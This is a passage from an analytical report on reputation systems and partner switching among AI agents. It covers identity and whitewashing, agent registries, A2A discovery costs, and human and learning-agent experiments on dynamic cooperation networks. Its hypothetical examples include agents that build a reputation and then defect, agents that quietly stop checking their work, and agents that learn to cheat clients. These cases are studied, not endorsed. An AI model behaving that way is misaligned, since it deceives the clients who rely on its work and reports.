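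Calculating reputations from the point of view of whoever is asking is a partial defense. Feldman and Chuang's 2005 survey, *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems*, cites a proof by Cheng and Friedman that no reputation score can resist fake identities if it depends only on the pattern of ratings. An attacker could copy the whole network of ratings and give one of its own names the best position in the copy. Scores calculated from a fixed starting point, such as the buyer, can resist this under certain conditions. Feldman, Lai and colleagues used such a score, in which a user believes another's claims only as far as a chain of real service connects them. It supported cooperation even when a third of the population colluded. But an honest newcomer has no such chain either, so it still has to accept worse treatment at first.

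### What a record attaches to

A person's reputation normally stays with that person. An AI agent's reputation could be attached to any of several parts of the agent, and its operator can change most of those parts separately.

| Record attached to | How a defector can escape it | What can change without affecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Use another model | Prompt, memory and tools |
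| Prompt | Rewrite it | Model and memory |
| Cryptographic key | Generate a new key | Everything, including the owner if the key changes hands |
| Operator's account | Open another account | Any of the operator's agents |
| Legal person | Set up another company | Any of the company's agents |

Weights alone are a poor choice because thousands of unrelated agents may use the same model. Even together, the weights and the prompt do not fully determine behavior. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports a small experiment on this, using GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The experiment changed an agent's description of itself from careful to decisive and let the agent accumulate memories of users who wanted quick, confident answers. Restoring the original description did not restore the original behavior while those memories remained.

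A cryptographic key is easy to check but proves only that the same party still controls it. A legal person, such as a company, is harder to replace, and its record would survive if it deleted an agent instance. However, that record covers all the company's agents. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* cites findings that reputation scores can stop supporting cooperation when they belong to groups instead of individuals. If an operator ran 500 agents under one score, one agent's conduct would barely affect the score.

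*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) defines an agent as its identity, memory and executable code, which can stay the same when the model is replaced. This definition suits a user who wants an assistant to finish a task after an upgrade. It is less useful to a trading partner, who wants to predict the agent's behavior, because the model still affects its behavior.

### When the name outlasts the model

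An agent's reputation record can become unreliable even if nobody swaps a bad identity for a new one, because an operator can put a different model behind a trusted name. According to *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026), classic reputation systems for file-sharing networks assume fairly stable identities and do not directly address cases where an agent's code is replaced.

An upgrade may improve a model's average performance but harm customers who relied on a particular skill. Researchers call the cases that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong "negative flips". *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) argues that earlier work compared models independently or measured drift within one model, without isolating the effect of replacement. It proposes holding everything outside the model fixed, replacing the model, and measuring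 whether the agent still keeps its commitments.

Feldman, Lai and colleagues simulated a deliberate version of this problem with "traitors", users who build a good reputation and then defect under the same name. When users kept long records, cooperation lasted until one cooperator turned traitor after 600 rounds. Others saw how much it earned and copied it, and cooperation collapsed. When users considered only recent behavior, they detected traitors quickly and cooperation stayed high.

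Suppose an agent completes 1,000 jobs without failure, then switches to a new model that fails half the time. After 100 more jobs, its lifetime success rate is still 95 percent, but its rate over the last 20 jobs is about 50 percent.

Shorter records, however, make whitewashing more attractive. *Tempting the Agent* models an agent whose business depends on both its score and the depth of its track record. After misbehaving, the agent can keep its name, which lowers its score but preserves the depth, or take a new name and lose both. If customers look only at the last 20 jobs, a long track record brings in little more business than a short one, so the agent loses less by abandoning it.

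Restarting an agent's record whenever its model changes would avoid relying on outdated evidence, but honest operators would have to earn trust again after every upgrade. This would give them a reason to delay upgrades or hide them, and customers usually cannot see which model answers a request. A milder rule would keep the old record, mark the date of the change and give more weight to jobs done after it.

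### Registries that are already running

ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on blockchains, went live on Ethereum in January 2026. It has one registry for identities and another for customer feedback. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined all activity on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
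| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a live endpoint | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged for coordinated Sybil behavior | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The registry bars an agent's owner and operators from rating it, but this has little effect if they can rate it from another address. *AgentValve* (2026) notes that one top rating can lift the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90 on all three blockchains. A whitewasher could therefore replace a bad record with a good one for a few cents. Entry is cheap for honest agents too, but customers learn almost nothing from the scores. Participants also give up some privacy, since feedback is public and remains visible even after the reviewer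 revokes it.

Identities in this registry are transferable, so an operator can sell a name together with its record. Friedman and Resnick cite work by Tadelis in which the chance to sell a name gives its owner a reason to behave well until the end. This could ease the last-round problem of short-lived instances, but the buyer of the name may behave differently from the seller.

The standard also includes a registry for independent checks of an agent's work, which would be better evidence than customer ratings, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version of the registry on these blockchains.

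### Proposals that make identities or ratings harder to fake

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rating method based on payments, which cost more to fake than reviews. It rates a supplier by the chains of payments that connect it to suppliers the buyer already trusts. The paper tests the method on records of 66 million agent transactions, worth $6.1 million in total, with simulated attackers. Manipulating the ratings seen by 813 buyers cost 20 percent of what those buyers spent, and was about 23 times as hard as manipulating a standard recommendation method. But the average payment was about 9 cents, so a fifth of a buyer's spending could be a small price for winning one large order. The method also requires access to records of who paid whom.

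*AgentValve* proposes a limit on payments instead. Each agent decides how much credit to extend to the agents it trusts, and adding fake members to an attacker's group does not increase the total credit that honest agents extend to the group. An honest newcomer would need someone to extend credit to it first.

Friedman and Resnick propose a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary verifies each person's identity and issues at most one identifier per person for each market or forum. Participants refuse to cooperate with anyone who uses an ordinary name, so honest newcomers take the identifier and avoid the poor treatment they would otherwise face at first. In the model, this restores full cooperation apart from mistakes.

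The intermediary does not have to know which identifier belongs to whom. The applicant writes the new identifier on a sheet of paper and sends it in a sealed envelope with a sheet of carbon paper. The intermediary checks who sent the envelope and signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the sheet with the identifier. Cryptography can do the same with digital messages. Participants still lose some privacy, because everything they do within one market is linked. Using the same identifier across more markets would make bad conduct harder to escape but would link more of a participant's activities.

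This scheme is harder to apply to AI agents because an operator may have good reasons to run many at once. If each operator had one identifier, all its agents would share a record. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes letting agents keep separate names but binding each to a human principal, so that others can see which agents belong together. This would expose agents that endorse others run by the same operator, but it would also show competitors how many agents an operator runs and what they do.

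Verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that others can check, could carry such information. A credential might state that a known company operates an agent without listing the company's other agents. The issuer would also have to limit or disclose how many credentials it gives to one party, because the threats listed in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* include a swarm of agents whose identities are each valid.

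The same list includes owners who deny responsibility for what their agents did. Making operators liable would address this if a victim could prove who ran the agent, and the operator would remain liable after deleting the instance or changing its model. The victim would still have to find the operator and pursue a claim, which is rarely worthwhile for a payment of 9 cents. Strict identity checks could also exclude individuals and small firms that cannot easily provide the required documents.

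### Fees and deposits

Entry fees are a simpler way to make new names expensive. With b = 3 and c = 1, a defector that needs a new name after each defection earns less than a cooperator if each name costs more than 1. A fee of that size takes about 1 percent of an honest agent's earnings over 50 rounds and 10 percent over 5 rounds. The fee goes to someone else, so no value is lost, as it would be if agents missed a round of cooperation.

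Friedman and Resnick point out that a single fee works badly when participants differ in wealth. In their example, players stay for 10 periods on average, and a unit of money matters 100 times as much to poor players as to rich ones. A fee large enough to offset the 1 unit of payoff a rich player gains by defecting costs a poor player 100 units, who can expect to earn only about 10. The fee therefore excludes poor players, but a lower one would not deter rich players. A market that served both large companies and individuals could face the same choice.

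A deposit is easier on honest participants because they get it back. In the example, a deposit slightly above 1 removes the gain from defecting if every defection is detected, but it must exceed 4 if only a quarter are. A deposit would also deter an instance from defecting in its last round, as long as the operator could not withdraw the money before the customer had checked the work. The main drawback, as Friedman and Resnick note, is that a central authority has to decide when a participant has misbehaved and should lose its deposit.

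## How fast AI agents switch partners compared with how fast they change strategy

The disagreement between the graph and well-mixed views is largely about one ratio, the number of times an agent changes partner for each time it changes strategy. The averaged game of Pacheco and colleagues approximates the results well once links change more than 100 times as fast as strategies. A fixed-graph model is suitable only if links outlast several strategy revisions. The buying agent in the earlier examples has an assumed ratio of 30 or 3,000.

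Documents from 2025 and 2026 show that a software agent can connect to a new partner with a few requests, and that some agents can change strategy just as quickly. Depending on what counts as a strategy, the same agent may switch partners thousands of times faster than it changes strategy, or more slowly.

### How an agent finds a new partner

*A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes an AI agent as a loop that consults a language model, acts, observes the result and repeats. One of the actions the agent can take is to search for a new partner. It can also learn its partners before a task begins, for example from a local file.

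The survey distinguishes five settings by who controls the set of possible partners. An application may come with its own set of agents, or an administrator may choose the agents on a company network. An agent may look for one known partner or search within a group of organizations that have agreed to trust one another. The fifth setting is open search across the internet, the only one in which an agent can find a partner that nobody selected in advance.

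Under the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a client that does not already know a supplier's domain needs a catalog to find the supplier's card. The A2A Project describes catalogs that clients can search by capability, but its 2025 documentation defines no standard way to query them. Google Cloud's registry checks uploaded cards and indexes the skills they list for keyword search, according to the company's *JSON schemas*. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and its project opened a preview of a public registry in September 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Before that, clients usually learned about tool servers from their own configuration files.

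The open market is still small. *We Have All the Cards* reports 310 valid agent cards across 36.1 million domains probed, fewer than one per 100,000. In *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, Lane (2026) checked 22,341 hosts linked to companies that offer APIs. He found 65 providers with a card, and only 10 of those passed all his structural checks. The figure of 10 is probably too low, because he counts the field name "supportedInterfaces" as an error, while *We Have All the Cards* lists it as a required field in version 1.0. Neither study counts agents that appear only in private catalogs.

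### One switch, step by step

Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, describes the version of the protocol that became final in March 2026. The client's code needs three calls: one fetches the card, one sets up a connection from it, and one sends the job and reads the replies. If the buying agent wants to replace its translation supplier, the whole process looks like this:

| Step | What happens | Where time or money goes |
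|---|---|---|
| Search | The buyer queries a catalog or uses a domain it already knows | One request, if a suitable catalog exists |
| Fetch the card | The buyer downloads a small public file | One request |
| Choose an interface | The buyer takes the first listed interface that it supports | Almost nothing, unless none matches |
| Vet the supplier | A model or a person checks the supplier's claims | A model call or staff time |
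| Get permission | The buyer presents credentials if the supplier requires them | Nothing with open access, otherwise registration |
| Agree on terms | The two operators settle price, liability and use of data | Negotiation, unless standard terms apply |
| Send the job | The buyer sends the document and any history the supplier needs | Processing charges and waiting time |
| Judge the result | The buyer checks the translation | Checking, and the price of any failed job |

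A2A covers fetching the card, choosing an interface and sending the job, and the card can list authentication requirements. The other steps happen largely outside the protocol and take most of the effort when a job is valuable or involves private data.

Incompatible versions can make even the simple steps fail. A client that supports only version 0.3 gets an error from an agent that supports only 1.0. The project moved the card to a new path on July 30, 2025, but 15 of the 65 providers Lane found a year later still used the old path. A client that followed the current specification would not find their cards.

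### What remains costly

Authentication is optional in A2A, so a supplier that doesn't require it can accept a job from a stranger immediately. Ghumare recommends leaving the agent card public and requiring authentication at the address that accepts jobs. Once a buyer has credentials for several suppliers, it can switch among them freely, so requiring permission slows the first connection to a supplier but usually not later ones.

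Contracts and security approvals work the same way. Neither Ghumare nor Jimenez and colleagues say how long they take or how much they cost, and both vary by company. Suppose a company takes five days to approve a supplier and handles one application at a time. Its agent can gain at most one new supplier every five days, even if it switches among approved suppliers 100 times a day. The approval process limits how fast the set of possible partners changes, and that limit is the one that matters for a graph model.

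Automated vetting is faster but makes mistakes. *We Have All the Cards* compared nine language models' judgments of the 310 cards with human labels. GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 cards that the human reviewers distrusted and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the acceptable ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but also flagged 46 percent of the acceptable cards, so a buyer using it would turn away many honest suppliers. The labels also covered only the cards' contents, so an agent with an acceptable card could still do bad work.

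A buyer cannot tell how reliable a supplier is by inspecting it, because A2A does not reveal an agent's model, tools or memory. The buyer has to test the supplier on real jobs. If a supplier fails one job in ten, 20 trial jobs give the buyer about an 88 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. A buyer that changes supplier after every job never completes such a test with any of them.

Test results also may not carry over between companies that offer the same model. Li, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that buyers should treat each host's version as a separate service, because price, speed, reliability and supported features can differ between hosts and change over time.

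### The cost of moving a conversation

A new partner may also need the history of the work. Providers charge less to reread text they still have in a cache, a temporary store of earlier processing. In *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of supplying this history for two model providers. They sent the same text to a provider that had recently processed it and to one that had not.

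| Length of history | New provider's charge compared with the old provider's cached charge |
|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 13 times |
| 100,000 tokens | 25 times |
| 200,000 tokens | 26 times |

The large multiples come from losing the cache discount. If neither provider had the text in its cache, the new one was about 44 to 47 percent cheaper.

At the list price the researchers give, reading the 200,000-token history costs the new customer about 3 cents. That would matter little for a large order, but it is a third of the average payment, about 9 cents, in the agent transactions that Ramji and colleagues examined.

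Delay may be a larger obstacle. With a history of 200,000 tokens, the old provider began its answer after 1.5 seconds and the new one after 71 seconds. Most of the difference came from the new provider being slow in general, since it took 41 seconds even with the text in its cache. The measurements cover only one pair of providers, so they don't establish how long the delay usually is.

In the earlier example with pairs, a switching delay of just over half a round was enough to make roving unprofitable. A 71-second wait is more than one round if the agents exchange work every minute, but less than a tenth of a round for the buying agent, which makes a purchase about every 14 minutes. A roving defector that takes one-off jobs has no history to move, so this delay mainly affects agents in long partnerships.

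An agent that takes over half-finished work may fail without the full history. Lu and colleagues also deleted single early observations from synthetic records of agents at work, and success fell from 100 percent to at most 1 percent, whichever observation they removed. A new translator can start on a separate document without any history.

### Services that switch on every request

Model-routing services have automated many of these steps. OpenRouter, a company that gives customers access to more than 400 models through one address, chooses a provider for every request. By its own account, it moves providers that had a significant outage in the last 30 seconds to the back of the line, then favors cheaper providers, weighting each by the inverse square of its price. Customers can change models by editing one line of code.

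Suppose three stable providers host the same model at $1, $2 and $3 per million tokens. They receive about 73, 18 and 8 percent of first attempts, respectively. If the service draws a provider independently for each request, two consecutive requests go to different providers 42 percent of the time, without the customer asking for a change. This switching depends on price and outages. Customers can exclude providers they dislike, and requests that involve tools go through a separate step that factors in quality.

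Such a change can be a partner switch for one party and a strategy revision for another. A customer that buys computing from a new host has switched partners. If the translation agent's operator lets the service pick a different model for each prompt, the agent's clients still deal with the same supplier, but its behavior may have changed, so for them the change may be a strategy revision.

In practice, users switch models less than the technology allows. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) analyzed the company's logs from January 2024 to April 2026. Seventy percent of accounts had used at least two providers, but in the last month covered, only 36 percent of applications used more than one model. *State of AI* (2026), another study of usage on the same service, describes groups of early users who stay with a model that fits their needs.

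An account may run several applications, each tied to a different model, so the high figure for accounts does not show frequent switching. The figures also cover choices of model, not of trading partner. But they show that many applications keep one supplier for at least a month, even though changing it takes one line of code.

### How often strategies change

An agent can change its behavior without changing its strategy. A Tit-for-Tat player that defects after its partner defects is still following the same rule. Its strategy changes only if it would now respond differently to the same history. If the translation agent begins to skip its final check for every new client, it has revised its strategy, whether the cause was a new model or something it read a minute earlier.

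Replacing the model is often the slowest way to change an agent's strategy. Borri and colleagues list the releases of Grok-2 in August 2024, Grok-3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 in July 2025, with gaps of 188 and 142 days. They also count 29 major releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek in a sample running from early 2024 to early 2026, or about one per developer every four to five months. IBM released Granite 3.0 and Granite 4.0 almost a year apart.

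Operators can skip a new release, but when a provider retires a hosted model, every agent that still depends on it must change at about the same time, regardless of what the agent has been earning. Copying models usually have agents revise one at a time, so they describe such a simultaneous change poorly.

Usage data suggest that customers may replace models faster than they leave developers. Borri and colleagues found that, on average, 35 percent of the ten most used models by tokens were still in the top ten 12 weeks later, compared with 85 percent of the top ten developers. If a developer is the partner and a model version is its strategy, strategies changed faster than partners among the market leaders. But these are market totals, so they don't show what any one customer did.

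Fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, lets an operator change an agent's strategy without waiting for a new model release, but the operator has to collect the examples, run the training and test the result. Editing the prompt is simpler because the new instructions can apply to the next request. How quickly the strategy changes then depends on how often the operator reviews the agent and who has to approve changes.

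Routing can make even model replacement fast. *MTRouter* (2026) tests a system that can choose a different model at each turn of a task. In its results, switching more often did not by itself make a router perform better, probably in part because each switch loses some of the benefit of cached text.

An agent can also adapt through its context, the text its model receives before each decision. In the loop that Jimenez and colleagues describe, the result of each action is added to the context for the next decision. If three suppliers in a row deliver unchecked work, a buying agent may conclude that careful work is unprofitable in this market and stop checking the work it passes on to its own clients. It would then have changed strategy after three jobs, without any edit to its prompt or model.

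The same loop limits how fast the agent can switch partners. If it makes one decision at a time, ten passes through the loop allow at most ten changes of partner and give it ten chances to revise its strategy. Switching partners is then no faster than revising strategy unless the agent ignores most of what it observes or contacts several partners at once. The deletion experiment by Lu and colleagues did not test cooperation, but it shows that one observation in the context can determine whether an agent completes a task.

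This kind of adaptation is lost if each job starts with an empty context, because the agent returns to the behavior its prompt and model produce. It can persist if the agent saves what it learned, as happened in the *Layered Mutability* experiment. The agent also adapts from its own experience and need not copy an agent with a higher payoff, so a similar ratio of partner switching to strategy change does not guarantee the results of models based on copying.

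### Two hypothetical agents

In the first hypothetical case, a purchasing agent buys 100 translations a day and picks a new seller for each one. Each job starts with an empty context, and the operator revises the agent's prompt once a week. The agent therefore changes partners about 700 times per strategy revision.

That is well above 100, so a well-mixed population with averaged payoffs is a suitable model if the sellers come from a large market and also change strategy slowly. But the agent leaves every seller after one job, so switching partners does not change the dilemma unless the agent remembers sellers or can consult their records.

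If only 12 approved sellers are available, the agent switches sellers just as often but deals with each one about 58 times a week. If the list outlasts several prompt revisions, a graph with 12 neighbors describes the agent's interactions better, as in the earlier example of an approved list.

The result also depends on the assumption that the weekly prompt determines the strategy. For the same agent and the same 100 purchases a day, other definitions give very different ratios:

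| What changes the strategy | Partner changes per strategy revision |
|---|---|
| Adaptation at every turn, with five turns per job | 0.2 |
| Lessons saved after every job | 1 |
| Weekly prompt revision | 700 |
| A new model every 130 days | 13,000 |

The relevant row is the one for the fastest change that affects whether the agent cooperates with its next partner. The ratio still depends on the weekly prompt change if the agent's saved lessons only improve its spelling. But if the agent learns to cheat from those lessons, the ratio is about 1, and neither a fixed graph nor the averaged game is a good approximation.

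The second hypothetical agent works in a fixed company pipeline, where it receives documents from one agent and passes them to another. It can revise its strategy at each of its 200 turns a day, and the company replaces one of its two neighbors every 90 days. If it revises at every turn, it makes 18,000 revisions per partner change, or about 0.00006 partner changes per revision.

A fixed graph with two neighbors describes who meets whom in this case. But the agent learns from its own results, so the condition b/c > 2 for death-birth copying does not apply directly. A better model would keep the graph, replace copying with learning, and treat each link as a long repeated game. If the agent did not adapt and the company only replaced its model every 130 days, the ratio of partner switches to strategy changes would rise to about 1.4. Links would still last about 180 days on average, which is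 longer than one strategy would last but too short to span the several strategy revisions that a fixed graph model requires.

### Logs that would measure the rates

Measuring the ratio in a deployed system requires dated records of each job that identify both agents and their operators and note whether each side did what it agreed to do. These records would give the play and linking rates and show whether agents leave bad partners sooner than good ones. They would also have to distinguish new partners from old ones with a new name or address.

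Measuring the revision rate requires a history of each agent's prompts, models and saved memory. A client's A2A logs do not contain this history for its partners, because the protocol does not reveal what runs behind an agent's address. Researchers would need to match records from both sides or get them from a marketplace that runs the agents itself.

Published data cover only parts of this comparison. The payment records that Ramji and colleagues used show who paid whom and could give a linking rate for paid work, but they do not show when a payer's prompt or model changed. The logs that Borri and colleagues used record each account's daily use of each model version. They would show an upgrade or a move to a rival developer, but not the order of requests within a day or any prompt edits. The retention and multiple-model shares in that study are not switching rates. Neither study reports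 partner changes per strategy revision for the same agents, so there is no measured ratio to replace the hypothetical ones.

Even complete version histories would not show how an agent adapts within a context. To detect this, an operator could save copies of the agent's context at several points, then run the agent from each copy with the same unfamiliar partner. If the agent cooperated more or less often from later copies than from earlier ones over many trials, it had changed its strategy.

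## Whether faster switching raises cooperation: experiments with people and with reinforcement learners

Even a marketplace operator who could measure how often agents change partners per change of strategy would still need to know whether a higher rate helps cooperation. In the models, this depends on how selectively agents leave their partners and how quickly they find new ones. Several researchers have tested the effect directly by varying how often people, or programs that learn from rewards, may change partners.

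### Fixed, reshuffled, slow and fast networks

Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, compared four rules for changing partners. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013), in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, reused the data and described the design. Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short paid tasks, and played in groups that averaged 20 people. A cooperator gave up 50 points per neighbor and each neighbor received 100, so this was a donation game with b/c = 2. Each person made one choice per round, which applied to all neighbors. Each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, which gives an average of five rounds. At the start, one in five possible links existed, or about 3.8 per person.

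In two of the conditions, the software picked some pairs at random after each round. One member of each pair learned what the other had just done and could then cut the link between them, or create one if there was none.

| Condition | Change after each round | Cooperation over time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | Fell |
| Reshuffled | A new random network | Fell |
| Slow | One member of each of 10% of pairs could change the link | Fell |
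| Fast | One member of each of 30% of pairs could change the link | Stayed high |

Switching was blind in the reshuffled condition. Partners changed faster there than in any other condition, yet cooperation declined, so high turnover alone did not help. In the fast condition, switching was selective because participants mostly cut links to defectors and made links to cooperators. But the two conditions differ in speed as well as in choice, so a condition that replaced 30 percent of links at random would have made a cleaner comparison.

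The decline on fixed networks agrees with the rule b/c > k, since b/c was 2 and k was 3.8, although people may not revise their strategies as the rule assumes. Each person made about one linking decision per round under slow updating and almost three under fast updating. Jordan and colleagues explain that cooperators attracted and kept more cooperating partners under fast updating, and that this incentive to cooperate was too weak when only 10 percent of pairs could change.

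These percentages measure opportunities to switch, and participants did not take all of them. In the fast condition, most opportunities led to new links at first. By the fifth round, the most common outcome was no change, and people broke links about as often as they made them. Little switching in an agent market's logs could therefore mean that the threat of leaving is keeping agents cooperative.

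Jordan and colleagues also found that defectors in the fast condition were fairly likely to start cooperating whatever their neighbors did, which the researchers attribute to a wish to attract new partners. The experiment is good evidence about selective switching, but because participants did not see what their neighbors had earned, it does not test models in which agents copy higher earners.

### How much switching is enough

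Fehl, van der Post and Semmann (2011), in *Co-evolution of behaviour and social network structure promotes human cooperation*, found more cooperation when participants could break links than on static networks, even though links were updated about as slowly as in the other 2011 experiment, where slow updating had failed. That failure had seemed to fit the imitation model of Santos and colleagues, in which cooperators took over only above a critical speed of rewiring. Participants in the Fehl study played a separate repeated game with each partner, so they could punish one defector without harming everyone else, as software agents also can.

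*Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating* (Wang, Suri and Watts, 2012) varied the speed much more widely. Groups of 24 people played 12 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, starting with five neighbors each. Depending on the treatment, each player could make up to one, three or five partner updates after every one, three or six rounds. An update meant either cutting a link, which needed no consent, or proposing one to a player of their choice, who had to agree. Players could see everyone's choices from up to five previous rounds.

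When updates came every round or every three rounds, cooperation mostly stayed between 80 and 100 percent until it collapsed near the end of the game. One update every three rounds, or three in the whole game, was enough to raise cooperation significantly above its level on a fixed network. More frequent updates added progressively less. Wang and colleagues found no threshold. In a later set of trials, 23 updates per round raised cooperation hardly more than five did.

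Only 108 people took part in the 94 games, which had 24 players each, so each person played about 21 games on average. Wang and colleagues included experience in their statistical model, but these were practiced players, and newcomers might have needed longer to learn whom to avoid.

The payoffs affected how players used their updates. Two cooperators earned 4 points each, and two defectors earned 1 each. When a defector played a cooperator, the defector earned 7 and the cooperator lost 1. Finding another cooperator was therefore worth 4 points per round and dropping a defector only 1, so cooperators spent their updates on new links. They accepted about 40 percent of proposals from defectors, and only 10 percent of all updates were deletions. By the fourth round, players with three or five updates per round had linked to nearly everyone. Even with almost nobody left to add, they rarely dropped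 the few defectors that appeared later. They began to defect instead, and defection spread.

In the later trials, Wang and colleagues raised the number of points a cooperator lost when paired with a defector from 1 to 5, and made two paired defectors lose 1 point each. Cooperators now lost more from a link with a defector than they gained from a new link with another cooperator, and defectors no longer gained from links with one another. Link deletions rose to 22 percent of updates. In seven of nine trials, cooperation exceeded 90 percent in nine of the 12 rounds.

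In the donation game, adding a cooperating partner gains an agent b − c per round, and dropping a defector saves it c. An agent that can make only a few partner changes should therefore drop a defector first only if b/c is below 2. With b = 3 and c = 1, it does better to add another cooperator. When switching is easy, the agent can do both. But if each new partner needs a credential check or a security approval, agents may keep defectors while they look for cooperators, which would make the penalty for defection smaller than the models assume.

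### Why the fastest switching can weaken the penalty

A larger experiment found that cooperation was highest at an intermediate switching speed. *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* (Shirado, Fu and colleagues, 2013) reports 90 sessions with 1,529 people, each of whom took part once. The payoffs and the linking rule matched those of the 2011 experiment. Groups averaged 17 people and played 15 rounds without knowing when the game would end. The share of pairs whose link could change after each round was set at one of nine values from 0 to 100 percent, with ten sessions at each value.

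About 65 percent of participants cooperated at the start, at every speed. Cooperation held up best when 70 percent of pairs were open to change, and visibly declined at 0, 30 and 100 percent. Shirado and colleagues emphasize the shape of the curve more than the exact location of the peak, which is sensible because they ran only ten sessions at each speed.

The decline at 30 percent conflicts with the stable cooperation that Rand and colleagues found at the same speed. The longer games may partly explain this, since a slow decline is easier to see over 15 rounds than over five.

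At low speeds, participants wanted more links and accepted defectors to get them. When 70 to 90 percent of pairs were open to change, cooperators cut links to defectors faster than defectors could make new ones. When every pair was open to change, cooperators linked to many defectors in the first rounds, and defectors kept coming back after cooperators cut them off. Some cooperators then gave up and defected. Cooperation was much easier to lose than to regain, because a cooperator had an even chance of switching to defection once fewer than about 42 percent of its neighbors cooperated, while a defector had an even chance of switching to cooperation only when about 86 percent did.

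The linking rule limits the effect of faster switching, as a simple calculation that is not part of the study illustrates. Suppose cooperators always cut or refuse links to defectors, while defectors always want links to cooperators. If a share w of pairs is open to change after each round and either member is equally likely to decide, a dropped defector waits an average of 2/w rounds before it can link to the same cooperator again.

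| Pairs open to change per round | Average wait before the defector returns |
|---|---|
| 10% | 20 rounds |
| 30% | 6.7 rounds |
| 70% | 2.9 rounds |
| 100% | 2 rounds |

In a 15-round game, a defector that loses a link usually never regains it at the slowest of these speeds, but regains it after two rounds at the fastest. The cooperator also benefits from speed, because it waits equally long for a chance to cut a bad link. Since both waits shrink together, a given cooperator and defector end up linked half the time at any speed, while two cooperators end up linked all the time.

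In the active-linking model, these shares give r = (1 − 0.5)/1 = 0.5. Cooperation can hold only if r exceeds c/b, which is also 0.5 in this experiment, so the condition is narrowly missed. The calculation does not produce the peak at 70 percent, which depended on how participants changed their behavior during the game. But it suggests that one-sided linking left cooperators little margin at any switching speed.

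If new links needed consent from both sides, cooperators in this calculation would refuse defectors. Links between the two types would disappear, and faster updating would only help, by ending them sooner. Shirado and colleagues expect that requiring consent would have changed their results, and consent is probably an important reason Wang and colleagues found no harm from high speeds. But the two experiments also differed in payoffs, how participants found partners and how experienced participants were, so only a study that varied both consent and speed could confirm its role.

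Software agents could switch partners even faster than participants did in the fastest condition. Participants played every neighbor once between linking stages, so a dropped defector missed at least one game with that neighbor. An agent that can find another partner within seconds may not miss any games. If so, being dropped is too small a penalty to stop roving defectors, as in the pair model without a switching delay, unless the next partner knows about the defection and refuses to deal.

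### What participants knew and what they could build

Knowledge of past behavior could explain some of the benefit of switching. *Reputation drives cooperative behaviour and network formation in human groups* points out that participants in the earlier experiments on changing networks always had some information about their opponents' past actions. So it was unclear whether cooperation rose because people could leave their partners or because they knew whom to approach.

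*Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks* reports an experiment with 2,675 people that separately varied whether links could change and how much participants knew about one another's reputations. Reputations influenced whom people chose as partners, but only the ability to change links affected how much they cooperated. This supports the pair models, in which agents leave based on their own experience. It is less reassuring for one-off jobs, where the buyer learns about the supplier only after being harmed.

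In the same experiment, some networks started with tight clusters and others with random links. Initial clustering predicted cooperation when links were fixed but not when they could change. An operator who arranges agents in small groups to protect cooperation may therefore gain little unless the groups last.

Partners can also have a reason to stay together when leaving is easy. Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues (2019), in *Strong links promote the emergence of cooperative elites*, let 384 students in groups of 12 propose and cut links freely for at least 25 rounds. In some groups, two people who had been linked for three rounds could agree to double or quadruple the stakes of their game. Groups that could go directly to fourfold stakes cooperated more than groups with no such option and earned four to five times as much in total. The evidence for the difference in cooperation is tentative,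 because the difference appeared in comparisons between pairs of conditions but not in the overall test.

Participants with the fourfold option cut more ordinary links to defectors and kept the strong links they had formed. Buying agents could similarly give large orders only to suppliers that had completed several small ones. A supplier that left or changed its name would have to start again with small orders, even though switching was free. This works like newcomer dues, except that the newcomer gets less business instead of worse treatment.

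A marketplace that recommends partners can also affect cooperation. Zhu (2026), in *Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions*, describes an experiment by Shirado and Christakis in which extra chances to leave partners raised cooperation. Randomly encouraging links between cooperators and defectors lowered it, because a new defecting neighbor usually harmed a cooperator more than the cooperator improved the defector. In another experiment, a learning program did better by encouraging such links early and discouraging them later. A directory that spreads orders evenly to give every agent a chance may resemble encouraging links at random.

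In all of these experiments, people could switch partners without paying a fee. The experiments show what happens when people get more or fewer chances to switch, but not how a fee would change their behavior.

### Programs that learn when to leave and when to cooperate

Reinforcement learners start without the habits of fairness and retaliation that people bring to an experiment, so experiments with them can test whether rewards alone are enough to produce selective switching. *Co-Learning of Strategy and Structure Achieves Full Cooperation in Complex Networks* (Fan, Leung and Turrini, 2025) adapts the active-linking model so that agents learn both how to play and which partners to keep.

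The population has 100 agents, and at the start every agent is linked to every other. Two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 0. A defector earns 5 from a cooperator, which loses 1. Each step of the simulation is either one game between two linked agents or one review of a random pair. A review works differently for the two kinds of pair:

- If the agents are linked, each sees the other's last move and either can end the link, unless it is an agent's only one.
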